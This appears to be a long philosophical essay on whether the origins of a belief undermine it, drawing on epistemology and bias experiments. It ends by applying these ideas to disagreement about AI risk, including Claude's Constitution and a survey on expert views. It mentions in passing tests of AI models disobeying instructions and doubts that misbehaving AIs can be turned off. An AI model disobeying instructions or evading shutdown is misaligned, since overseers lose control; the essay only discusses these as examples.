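Even if White is right, his objection protects only the person who did the checking. When one person gives the merits reply to another, the listener learns that the speaker checked the argument and approved. He has little choice but to treat her as an instrument. If he wants more than that, he has to read the argument himself and rely on his own standards.

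A harder problem is that she has to estimate *q*, and she will use her own standards to do it. Suppose the believer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her group distorted her check and a 90 per cent chance that the doubter's department distorted his. The doubter thinks the reverse. Both start at even odds, the believer accepts the argument, the doubter rejects it, and each takes both verdicts into account. She ends up 90 per cent confident in the argument, and he ends up 10 per cent confident. They used the same formula on the same two verdicts, so their disagreement comes entirely from their different estimates of *q* for the two groups.

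Facts about who finds an argument convincing can help with this. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, describes Reggie, who believes in God because of some philosophical arguments and the testimony of people he grew up with. Reggie notices that reasons like his mostly convince people raised in communities like his own. He realises that with another upbringing he would not have believed, even with the same evidence. He has no reason to think that his community is worse informed than others, and he has had a reasonable answer to every problem unbelievers have shown him in his arguments. If he replies that his arguments stand on their merits, his reply is about as good as such replies get.

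To use invented figures, the arguments convince 80 in 100 people who grew up as Reggie did and 20 in 100 who grew up elsewhere. If Reggie knows this, he could have predicted before hearing the arguments that they would probably convince him, and he would have made the same prediction whether or not they were sound. Unless he has reason to think he judges better than the people he grew up with, his own verdict adds almost nothing to what the two figures already show.

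The figures don't show whose upbringing distorted their judgement. Most people in Reggie's community might accept the arguments whether or not they were good, or most people outside it might reject them either way. If upbringing influences both groups equally strongly, Reggie can compare how many people in each group went against theirs. Here it is 20 in 100 in both groups, which favours neither answer. If 35 in 100 outsiders had accepted the arguments and only 10 in 100 insiders had rejected them, he would have some reason to think the arguments are good. He can make this comparison with the arguments bracketed, because he only has to count people.

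### Silva's argument against White

Silva uses the example of Reggie to argue against a claim he finds in White, that learning where a belief came from can never by itself reduce a person's justification for holding it. He assumes the claim is true and derives a contradiction.

Suppose Reggie has heard the philosopher Alvin Plantinga lecture on two dozen or so arguments for God's existence, and has researched the premises carefully. He now justifiably believes that God exists, and that his evidence entitles him to be exactly 90 per cent confident of it. Later he notices the pattern in who accepts such arguments, feels uneasy, and lowers his confidence to 88 per cent.

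Silva thinks this small drop is at least reasonable, meaning that nobody could blame Reggie for it, since the news certainly looks relevant. But if origins never reduce justification, Reggie is still justified in believing that his evidence supports exactly 90 per cent confidence. He would then reasonably hold that belief while reasonably being only 88 per cent confident. Silva thinks nobody can reasonably be in this position, because it means failing to follow one's own view of the evidence. He therefore argues for rejecting the claim that origins never matter by themselves. He thinks a similar argument works against Elga and Schoenfield, who hold that news about origins reduces justification only in some circumstances.

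White can respond, because "reasonable" here means little more than "blameless". Someone who innocently misjudges what is relevant may be blameless for each of two attitudes that don't fit together, and perhaps for holding both. Silva replies that anyone who defends White this way must say the same about *every* such case, which he finds startling. But White's defender can explain all the cases in the same way, by saying that the news looks relevant but isn't. The argument seems only to move the dispute to whether people can blamelessly ignore their own view of the evidence.

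Silva asks only for a slight drop in confidence and lets the reader decide what counts as slight. The calculation can require a larger drop. A reader who was nearly certain of an argument, and then learns that *q* is 0.5, may have to lower their confidence to two thirds.

### Using standards to test themselves

The believer has to use some standards to estimate how reliable her standards are. This raises the problem of epistemic circularity, which is using a way of forming beliefs to show that it is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, explains it with the senses. Suppose you want to show that perception is reliable, so you collect a large number of perceptual beliefs and find that 97 per cent of them are true. If one of them is somebody's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you check it by looking out of the window, which also uses perception. A camera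 wouldn't avoid the circularity, since somebody has to look at the photograph.

This is subtler than assuming what one is trying to prove. The premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of perception, but nobody could learn that they are true without already trusting perception.

Alston nevertheless thinks that such an argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch, with no strong reason for doubt, is enough to justify believing that it is there. Then you don't first have to justify the claim that perception is reliable. You can start with justified beliefs about birds and trees and infer from them that perception is reliable. The argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts his senses, because he won't accept the premises. It can still reassure someone who relies on her senses and wonders whether she has good reason to.

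The merits reply may neither persuade the critic nor reassure the believer. The critic doubts the believer's standards, so hearing that the argument meets them gives him no reason to trust those standards. The believer can reassure herself in Alston's way only if she has no strong reason for doubt, and by the time she gives the reply she may well have one.

Many philosophers think Alston makes reassurance too easy. In Jonathan Vogel's best-known example, a driver has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge was right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she concludes that the gauge is very reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and hardly anyone thinks she has learned anything about the gauge.

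Vogel aimed the example at theories on which a belief can be knowledge simply because a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, such a theory seems to imply that the driver knew each of her premises. Stewart Cohen, a different philosopher from the Cohen who chose Oxford, argued that the problem arises more widely, for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Such theories are hard to avoid, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that many current accounts of knowledge and justification allow people to learn from circular arguments, even though most people feel that something is wrong with such arguments.

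Michael Titelbaum objects that the driver's procedure could not have produced evidence against the gauge. She compares the gauge only with a belief she got from it, so the two are bound to match. In the calculation, her check has *q* equal to 1, so passing it should not change her confidence.

By this test, the merits reply is not usually bootstrapping, because the believer could have rejected the argument. If she once gave up a version of it that her friends liked, that is some evidence that her standards don't simply approve whatever the group approves. But if she then argues that the group must have given her good standards, since they led her to accept a good argument, she is checking her standards against a verdict that came from them, as the driver did.

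A check that an argument could have failed may still be a poor one. If *q* is 0.9, an unsound argument has a one in ten chance of failing, but passing raises the believer's confidence that the argument is sound only from 50 to 53 per cent. Titelbaum's objection therefore identifies the worst checks but doesn't show how good the others are.

### Harmless circles

Some circular reasoning looks much better than the driver's. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* compares three examples. Someone who uses a crystal ball to confirm that the crystal ball works is being foolish, since the ball is plainly unreliable. Someone who trusts a witness solely because the witness says he is reliable is being dogmatic. But if the witness gives a long and detailed account, a listener can use it critically to judge his reliability without necessarily doing anything wrong.

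This is probably because a long account gives the witness many chances to contradict himself. The believer can test her standards similarly by applying them to many arguments and checking whether she approves any whose conclusions conflict. If she does, she has found a fault without outside help. If she doesn't, she has only weak evidence that her standards are sound, because a well-rehearsed liar is also consistent, and Street argued that judgements that share a distorting influence are too.

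Michael Bergmann thinks that whether a circular argument is harmful depends on whether the person already doubts the source it relies on, or ought to. Someone with no reason to distrust her memory can, it seems, rely on remembering a lecture in which she learned that memory is fairly reliable. Someone whose doctor has just told him that he has a serious memory disorder can't reassure himself by remembering the same lecture. Bondy argues that Alston's and Bergmann's defences of circular arguments both face important difficulties, so it is not settled that any such argument is harmless.

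If Bergmann is right, the merits reply works best against weak challenges and is harmful against stronger ones. Someone who merely sneers that the believer got her opinions from her friends may give her no new reason to doubt her standards, so she can say that she looked at the argument and it was good. But if he shows her a pattern like Reggie's, she ought to doubt her standards, and the same answer relies on those standards to dispel the doubt.

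She can still use the calculation after a serious challenge to her standards, provided she estimates *q* without relying on them. She could use a count of who was convinced, or a record of how often people from such groups have been right. Her pass then has the weight given by 1/*q*, and she can claim this without circular reasoning.

AI training gives a current example of endorsement that comes partly from the thing endorsed. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, and Claude also uses it to produce training material for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic hopes Claude will endorse the document's core values on careful reflection, and it collects feedback on the document from current models.

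Suppose that such training gave a model a 95 per cent chance of endorsing the document whether or not it was right, and that the model would otherwise judge perfectly. If the document had a 50 per cent chance of being right to begin with, the model's endorsement would raise that to about 51 per cent. Disagreement would be much more informative, and Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. But disagreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because it might result from a fault in the training, which Anthropic admits is imperfect. Anthropic also wants endorsement for a reason that doesn't depend on its being evidence. It thinks that merely imposed values are brittle and can crack under pressure, which could be true whether the values are good or bad.

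### The mathematics drug

Standards with a strange origin can still be good. White imagines a drug that gives a person mathematical ability, which other people can verify. Suppose a man who could never do mathematics takes it, and the next morning finds that he can tell which theorems are true. The drug is responsible for all his new standards, and a different drug might have made him just as confident of nonsense. If he has only his own sense that the theorems are obvious, he is in a bad position, because however often he checks them, he will be using the standards the drug gave him.

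Other people can get him out of this position by giving him 20 yes-or-no problems whose answers they already know. He gets them all right, which somebody guessing would do about once in a million attempts. He now has excellent reason to trust his new ability, and it no longer matters much that it came from a drug. He can even rely on it for problems the others haven't solved, as long as they are similar to the ones he got right.

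This works because the people who set the problems knew the answers and hadn't taken the drug. If they had taken it, their agreement would show only that it affects everyone in the same way. The believer and the doubter got their standards from friends and colleagues, which may seem a better source than a drug, but nobody knows the answer to the question they disagree about.

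## Experiments on judging arguments impartially

The people who tested the mathematics drug needed problems whose answers they already knew. When nobody knows the answer, psychologists can still give the same evidence to people on opposite sides of a question. If one side finds it strong and the other weak, something besides the evidence must explain the difference, even if everyone sincerely says they judged it on its merits.

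### The same evidence for both sides

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain why supporters and opponents disagreed.

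The students first saw only a study's result. Then they read about its methods, the criticisms of it and the researchers' replies, and rated the study from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and reported the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018; published in a journal in 2020). The table gives the average ratings of how well the researchers had done each study.

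| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 24 opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 50 supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 68 opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Both times, each side thought the study it agreed with was the better one. This result seems solid. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect of this kind when people read essays on two controversial issues.

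Lord and his colleagues also drew a more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. After seeing only a study's results on deterrence, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported moving in the direction of those results. But after reading the details and criticisms, both sides reported that even the study that went against their view had strengthened it. If these reports were accurate, careful reading mainly helped them to dismiss what they didn't like.

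However, the students only estimated how much their views had changed. Other researchers asked people for their views before and after reading and compared the answers. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that some people, but not many, become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

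The original experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock therefore gave people two reports chosen at random, which might both favour deterrence, both oppose it, disagree or be inconclusive. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the number of participants from 683 to 686. People who read two reports in favour of deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two reports against it. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents. In this and two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of the 24 average effects went in the direction of the evidence, though fewer than half were statistically significant. A few people may still have moved the other way, since these are averages.

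This is encouraging about the power of evidence, but it casts doubt on self-reports. The 118 people in the exact replication also reported that mixed evidence had strengthened their views, and the shifts they reported were two or three times as large as those the Stanford students reported. Yet when researchers compare people's views before and after they see that same evidence, the views don't seem to move further apart. Someone who gives the merits reply is also reporting how an argument affected them, and people seem to be poor at reporting this.

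### Is it biased to prefer the study one agrees with?

A surprising result can be a good reason to suspect a study. If a student measures the boiling point of water at sea level as 140 degrees, her teacher will rightly suspect the thermometer. MacCoun (1998) points out in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that some biases in how people read research don't break any rule of good reasoning.

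In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) turned this into an objection to experiments that give people evidence that suits or challenges their politics. Researchers often attribute the difference in how people rate the evidence to a desire to protect their side. But people with different politics usually also have different prior beliefs about the facts. Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence but not those beliefs, so the beliefs alone may explain the difference in ratings.

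An invented example shows how far this could explain the death-penalty ratings. In it, a good study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while a bad one is equally likely to report either answer. Two readers each begin by giving any study an even chance of being good. The supporter is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and the opponent puts the probability at 10 per cent. Both then read a study that finds deterrence. If they apply the ordinary rule for updating probabilities without error, the supporter will be 62 per cent confident that the study is good, and the opponent 26 per cent.

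The study should also change their minds in the same direction. The supporter goes from 90 to about 95 per cent, and the opponent from 10 to about 21. If they then read a similar study that finds no deterrence, they return to 90 and 10. So two perfectly careful readers could disagree about which study was better and still both move towards each study's finding, which is roughly what Guess and Coppock observed.

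In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can rationally become more convinced of opposite views after seeing the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock make the related point that this can happen if people disagree about how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true.

If Tappin and his colleagues are right, the death-penalty readers applied their standards faithfully and weren't careless. But if their families led them to start at 90 and 10 per cent, their families also partly shaped their ratings of the studies. The experiments therefore don't settle whether people should trust priors shaped by such influences, and the objection wouldn't settle it even if it explained every result.

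### Two designs that hold prior beliefs fixed

There is also evidence that prior beliefs don't fully explain how people judge arguments. In the experiments in *When beliefs yield*, participants who first affirmed another source of their self-worth found evidence against their own view of the death penalty more persuasive than other participants did. Ordinary belief updating can't easily explain this difference, because affirming one's self-worth provides no evidence about murder rates. The researchers concluded that people resist such evidence partly to protect their identity.

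Experimenters can also assign people a side at random. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 students from 12 American law schools a simulated injury case and randomly assigned each to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. The students predicted how a court would decide and judged what settlement would be fair. Earlier research had shown that, on average, lawyers and law students in such roles are overconfident and judge fairness in their own favour. Stark and Milyavsky wanted to know whether people who dislike ambiguity do this more. Random assignment should give the two groups much the same beliefs and standards at the start, and the experiment is too short for anyone to adopt a new theory of justice. If the two sides still disagree about what is fair, at least one of them has probably misapplied standards that both share, or looked mainly at the facts that helped its client.

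In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), participants read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They argued against the ones they disliked and accepted the others uncritically. A conclusion's low prior probability can justify some of this extra scrutiny, but it doesn't justify overlooking an obvious mistake in an argument for one's own side.

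### Seeing bias in other people

If people could tell when a bias was affecting them, their sincere reply that they had judged an argument on its merits would be strong evidence that they had. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people how susceptible they and others were to various biases. Stanford students compared themselves with the average American, members of a seminar with their classmates, and travellers at an airport with other travellers there. In all three surveys, people rated themselves as less biased than the others. The Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, but the members of a seminar can't on average be less biased than the seminar's average.

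In a second study, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against the average Stanford student on six traits, such as objectivity and selfishness. The researchers then told them that people tend to rate themselves as better than average. Students who had just done so still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In a final study, people explained their own and a partner's test results in self-serving ways, but saw bias only in their partner's explanation.

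*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports that other researchers have replicated the 2002 effects in preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data, but it also notes that the cause remains unclear. The wording of the questions might be partly responsible, since a person asked to rate both herself and "the average American" may assume the researcher expects two different answers.

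In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability were just as likely to see themselves as less biased than others. In two studies, the first with 482 undergraduates, they described classic errors of reasoning and asked people how prone they and others were to each. They also measured cognitive ability and how prone people actually were to some of the errors. Most errors of this kind are less common among people with higher ability, but this blind spot was, if anything, slightly larger in them. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so admitting that one is probably biased doesn't make one reason well.

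Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to how people look for bias. They judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. Someone who looks inward will mostly find a memory of trying to be fair, which unfair judges have too. In an experiment by Pronin and Kugler, which Ballantyne describes in a paper on biased thinkers, observers could read other people's reports of their own thoughts. The observers believed these reports but still thought the other people were more biased than themselves.

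So someone's claim to have judged an argument fairly is, on its own, very weak evidence that they did. Suppose 95 per cent of people who judged an argument fairly would say they had, and 90 per cent of those who judged it unfairly would say the same. If you first thought there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had judged fairly, hearing her say so should raise your estimate only to just over 51 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the increase must be small unless biased people are much less likely than fair ones to call themselves fair.

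### What if the result had been the opposite?

Telling people to be fair does little, because most of them believe they already are. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reused the death-penalty studies and asked some readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider at each step how they would have rated the same study if its result had been reversed. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first, and a parallel experiment on judging people's personalities had a similar outcome.

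Asking the question mainly corrects how people apply their standards. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty dismisses a study because it compared only ten pairs of states. She then realises that she would have accepted ten pairs if they had shown deterrence. Her complaint did not rest on a standard she held, or at least not on one she was willing to apply to both sides, so she should withdraw it.

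But the supporter in the earlier calculation could answer the question honestly without changing her judgement. She would say she gives the study a 62 per cent chance of being good, but would have given it only 26 per cent if it had found the opposite, because that result would have surprised her. The question is useful because it reveals her prior belief, but answering it doesn't show whether 90 per cent was a sensible starting point.

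A different exercise with nearly the same name, the commonly advised one of arguing against one's own first judgement, can make matters worse. Ballantyne quotes a warning from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that the more people try to do this, the more they often convince themselves that they were right. One likely reason is that people who struggle to think of a tenth objection may conclude that there are few good ones. Imagining a reversed result carries less of this risk, because the reader doesn't have to invent objections.

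### Analysing data without seeing the answer

It is better still not to know which side a result favours. In *Blind Analysis* (2015), MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend a method that some physicists already use. Before the researchers look at the data, a computer program changes them, for example by adding a secret number to every measurement or by swapping the labels on the groups. The researchers can still check for faulty instruments, decide which measurements to exclude and choose their calculations, but they can't tell which choices would help their favourite theory. Once they have settled the analysis, they restore the original data and accept whatever result they get.

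Researchers often check their programs for errors when they get an unexpected answer, but not when they get the one they expected. Even if they check competently, errors that produce welcome answers will survive more often. The method addresses this by hiding the answer, so that researchers have to decide when to stop checking without knowing what they have found.

In *Blind Analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter propose the method but don't test experimentally how much bias it removes. The method's main benefit, though, doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity or self-knowledge, because nobody can favour a result she can't see. This is an advantage over asking people to imagine the opposite.

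Like that question, though, blind analysis corrects how people apply their standards but mostly doesn't change the standards themselves. Suppose the believer and the doubter study how often an AI model disobeys its instructions in a test. If they agree on what counts as disobedience while the results are hidden, neither can adjust the definition afterwards to suit themselves. But if the believer's reading group taught her that such tests predict disasters, and the doubter's department taught him that they predict nothing, hiding the results won't change either opinion, and they will still disagree about what the agreed number means. Blind analysis also works better for measurements than for arguments, because a measurement's result can be hidden, but a reader can hardly assess an argument for catastrophe without noticing its conclusion.

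### Calling the other side biased

Someone who learns of these findings may decide that they explain why her opponents disagree with her. Ballantyne (2015) concludes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that people seldom have good reason to dismiss those who disagree with them as biased.

Someone in a dispute might reason that she is right, that her opponents are as clever and well informed as she is, and that only bias can explain their mistake. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including those who know far more. She would have a better case if the evidence for her side were overwhelming, as it is in a dispute with members of the Flat Earth Society, but few serious disputes are like that.

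Someone in a disagreement might instead claim that she is unbiased, so that if bias caused the disagreement, it must be on the other side. The philosopher Richard Fumerton argues roughly this way, saying that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, though he admits this may make him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne replies that research on the bias blind spot is higher-order evidence against such confidence, since people tend to think this about themselves whether or not it is true. Like a pilot who may be short of oxygen, Fumerton needs an instrument that the problem doesn't affect, so rechecking his arguments or looking inward again isn't enough.

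The most promising approach is to point to a particular influence. In an example from Christensen, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel in a school music contest, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct. But if he is also a professional judge specially trained to avoid favouritism, the fact that he is Aksel's father may no longer be enough reason to discount it.

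Ballantyne thinks people often make mistakes when they reason this way in harder cases. They overestimate how selfish others are, and blame someone's character for behaviour that circumstances explain. They also look for influences that might have biased an opponent but not for those that might have corrected the bias, such as the father's training. And an influence they identify in an opponent may have affected them too. For example, if you are Kirsten's aunt, the argument against Aksel's father applies equally to you.

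This shows that feeling unbiased is poor evidence of being unbiased, but not that both sides of every dispute are equally biased. Ballantyne infers that people who can't dismiss their opponents should let the disagreement lower their own confidence more than they usually do. He also suggests borrowing a practice from journals and universities, where editors and deans step aside from decisions in which they have a stake. It is less clear how anyone could step aside from her own opinions, and Ballantyne admits he isn't sure either.

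### A reason to investigate

Learning about an influence can matter even when it is too weak to refute anything. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) gives the example of Silvia, an apolitical historian of medicine whose father was a prominent communist. She reads confidential documents and concludes that Soviet doctors contained a plague outbreak in the 1930s. Her friend Sarah, who hasn't read them, says that Silvia's upbringing may have left her with an unconscious sympathy for communists.

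Yarandi thinks Silvia may keep her belief. Sarah's remark makes it somewhat more likely that Silvia is mistaken, but not likely enough to require her to give the belief up. It would be different if she learned that a skilled hypnotist had produced it. Yet Silvia has some reason to worry, and Yarandi argues that this gives her a reason to *do* something, namely investigate, though she isn't required to. If she does, she deserves credit and becomes a more trustworthy source, but if she says she has lost interest in the plague, nobody can fault her as a believer. Yarandi allows that Silvia's job as a historian might require more of her.

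This seems right about whether Silvia must investigate, but it leaves out how confident she should be if she doesn't. Yarandi addresses this only in a footnote, saying that on some views of belief the same remark could be sufficient reason to lower her confidence, even though she may go on believing. That would fit the dispute between the believer and the doubter, which is largely about probabilities. Learning where their standards came from might require both to adjust their confidence a little without requiring either to change sides.

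Yarandi describes three kinds of inquiry. Silvia can try to find out how strongly her upbringing affects her judgement, perhaps with psychological tests. This would be the most direct remedy, but he concedes that it is often impossible. She can also look for more evidence about the plague. This helps if her upbringing has only made her a little too trusting of these particular documents. It helps much less if her upbringing taught her how far to trust Soviet documents in general, because she will read the new ones in the same way.

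Silvia's third option is to show her documents to someone who hasn't been under the same influence and see whether they convince him. His agreement would suggest that the documents do support her conclusion, though it wouldn't prove that she had read them fairly. He will have had an upbringing too, but it only needs to have given him no special reason to think well or badly of Soviet doctors.

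## Claims about the origins of belief and doubt in AI risk

Critics on each side of the AI risk dispute try to explain how the other side formed its opinion. Some say that believers learned to expect a catastrophe from a small community with rich donors that recruits clever young people. Others say that doubters make their living from AI and don't want to hear that it is dangerous. Each explanation is probably true of some people. Either could show that some people trust their own judgment about whether AI is dangerous more than they should, but neither could settle whether it is.

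### What critics say about believers

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and set out their case in a 2024 paper. According to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence soon. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

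In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their paper, Gebru and Torres ask how building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work, became a dominant goal. They trace this goal to an older set of values. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the bundle "no less integral" to the race for AGI.

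This argument is awkward to use against believers in AI risk because it is about why people want to *build* AGI, and the people it describes include some who expect utopia and some who expect disaster. Cohen's twins could attribute their different churches to their upbringings because they were brought up differently. But if an enthusiast and a believer come out of the same reading group, the group doesn't explain why only the believer is frightened. It may well explain what they agree about, for instance that AGI is possible and will arrive soon. The believer therefore has some reason to re-examine that assumption, but so does a doubter who thinks that AGI is nearly here and will be harmless.

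*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply published in Asterisk, asks whether the label is informative. There is reason to doubt that it is, because singularitarianism is a prediction, transhumanism is mostly a wish, and rationalism in this sense is a group of people. A longtermist may think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and worry about pandemics instead. A debunking argument needs a particular influence and a particular belief, and we can't infer either from the label alone.

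A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many believers in AI risk write, makes a blunter complaint in *skeptical of the tescreal acronym read this*. Torres had conceded that people who call "TESCREAL" a slur are not entirely wrong, since Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous, and see the movement as the latest return of eugenics. The reader answers that the term is then simply an accusation. Even a fair accusation would have little bearing on whether people will lose control of AI, because people with ugly values can make accurate predictions. It is much more relevant to whether anyone should let them decide what to do about the future.

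Money is another proposed source of belief in AI risk. People who study catastrophe for a living need donors who take catastrophe seriously, and a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The company's motive may explain what some executives *say*, but a student with nothing to sell could believe the same thing. Warning of danger is also an odd way to advertise, because it invites regulation, and the sales talk that DAIR complains about is the promise of utopia. The point about donors is harder to answer, because a believer whose salary depends on the danger being real has an obvious reason not to look too hard for mistakes.

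### Convenient doubts

Critics of people who doubt AI risk say that disbelief suits them. Some doubters work for AI companies or own shares in them, and others have spent years learning to treat software as something people can fix when it breaks. Nearly everyone would also rather not think about dying.

Worsnip's account of such charges in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* fits the doubter well, though he doesn't discuss AI. He imagines Connor, a billionaire who has become sincerely convinced that income tax is theft. Connor's arguments are fairly sophisticated, and he thinks people who aren't billionaires should accept them too. Another character, Jennifer, is a philosopher who grew up in a religious tradition and still loves it. In her work, she defends the view that irrelevant influences on a belief don't matter.

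A belief can be convenient because it would suit someone for it to be true, or just because it is comfortable to hold. In Worsnip's example, if tax is theft, Connor doesn't have to choose between justice and his money. Even if it isn't, believing that it is will comfort him. Worsnip also mentions people who oppose government regulation and deny that climate change is serious. If there is no danger, they don't have to weigh it against the evils they see in regulation. Similarly, an engineer who enjoys building AI and doesn't want to hurt anybody can avoid a hard choice if AI is not dangerous.

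For doubters, both kinds of convenience point towards doubt. For believers they pull apart. Hardly anyone would find it convenient for the world to end, though someone whose friends and career depend on the danger may find it comfortable to believe in. So wishful thinking, where a person believes something because she wants it to be true, should mostly produce doubters. Motivated reasoning, where she reaches a belief because she wants to hold it, could produce either. (Anxious people do sometimes believe what they fear, so even the first half of this isn't certain.)

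Worsnip argues in three steps that people should be less confident in beliefs that are convenient for them. First, if someone's belief is just what we would expect motivated reasoning to produce, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning influenced it, since otherwise the match between his interests and his conclusions is a coincidence. Second, motivated reasoning makes people give too much weight to some evidence and too little to the rest, so the belief is probably less well supported than it seems to him. Third, a person who gets evidence that his belief is less well supported than it seems should become less confident in it.

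Worsnip doesn't say how much less sure, and it could be very little. Suppose half of all shareholders reason from their interests when they think about AI, and 95 per cent of those end up as doubters. If only half of the unbiased shareholders also end up as doubters, the chance that a doubting shareholder reasoned from his interests is 66 per cent, up from 50 per cent before we knew he was a doubter. If 90 per cent of the unbiased shareholders end up as doubters, the chance rises only to 51 per cent. Holding a convenient belief is therefore stronger evidence of bias when the belief is rare among people for whom it isn't convenient.

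Professional training differs from pay as an influence on belief. White points out that he wouldn't believe Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, but this is no reason to doubt the date. Worsnip's explanation is that learning something in a philosophy course doesn't suggest an irrational process, whereas reaching a convenient conclusion does. Much of an engineer's training likewise gave him true beliefs about how computers fail, and he would be foolish to discount them because he learned them at work. The critic has to show that the training also taught the engineer something without evidence, such as that a future system will fail in the same ways as present ones.

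### Can the doubter just look again?

Worsnip objects to White's advice to reassess the arguments, because a motive that biased the first assessment can also bias the second. He raises the same objection to the rule that people should keep a convenient belief if and only if the evidence supports it. A shareholder who tries to follow that rule will usually keep his belief because he thinks the evidence supports it, whether or not it does.

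Defenders of the rule can say this is his fault, because the rule required him to give up any belief that lacked support. Worsnip thinks we should judge a rule partly by what happens when real people use it. This relies on the disputed view that the truth about how to form beliefs depends partly on what we want from such rules. He also gives an argument that doesn't rely on that view. If people are bad at telling when their convenient beliefs are well supported, then perhaps they ought to discount those beliefs.

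Worsnip discusses an opposing argument from the philosopher Eyal Tal, who concludes that the shareholder should ignore a warning that his doubt is probably biased. If the doubt is rational, the warning is misleading. If it isn't, the warning is superfluous, because the evidence about AI already required him to change his mind.

Worsnip replies to Tal that a warning can be superfluous, in the sense that it supports what the evidence already supported, and still be very useful to someone who has misread the evidence. Smoke alarms are useful for much the same reason. When an alarm goes off, it is misleading if there is no fire, and if there is one, the smoke under the door was already reason enough to leave. People still shouldn't ignore alarms, because they sometimes miss the smoke.

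Worsnip also notes that philosophers often stipulate that the person's belief in these cases is well supported, and then ask whether learning about bias should trouble him. Given that stipulation, it is hard to see why it should. But nobody has such a guarantee about his own beliefs. In the AI dispute, each side tends to assume that its own members have good reasons as well as awkward incentives, without assuming the same about the other side.

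### What a survey found

People can study whether background affects opinions about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got answers from 111. The respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
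|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ considerably from the other respondents on most of these. But there were probably only seven of them, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey, so they are not a random sample of people who study AI safety.

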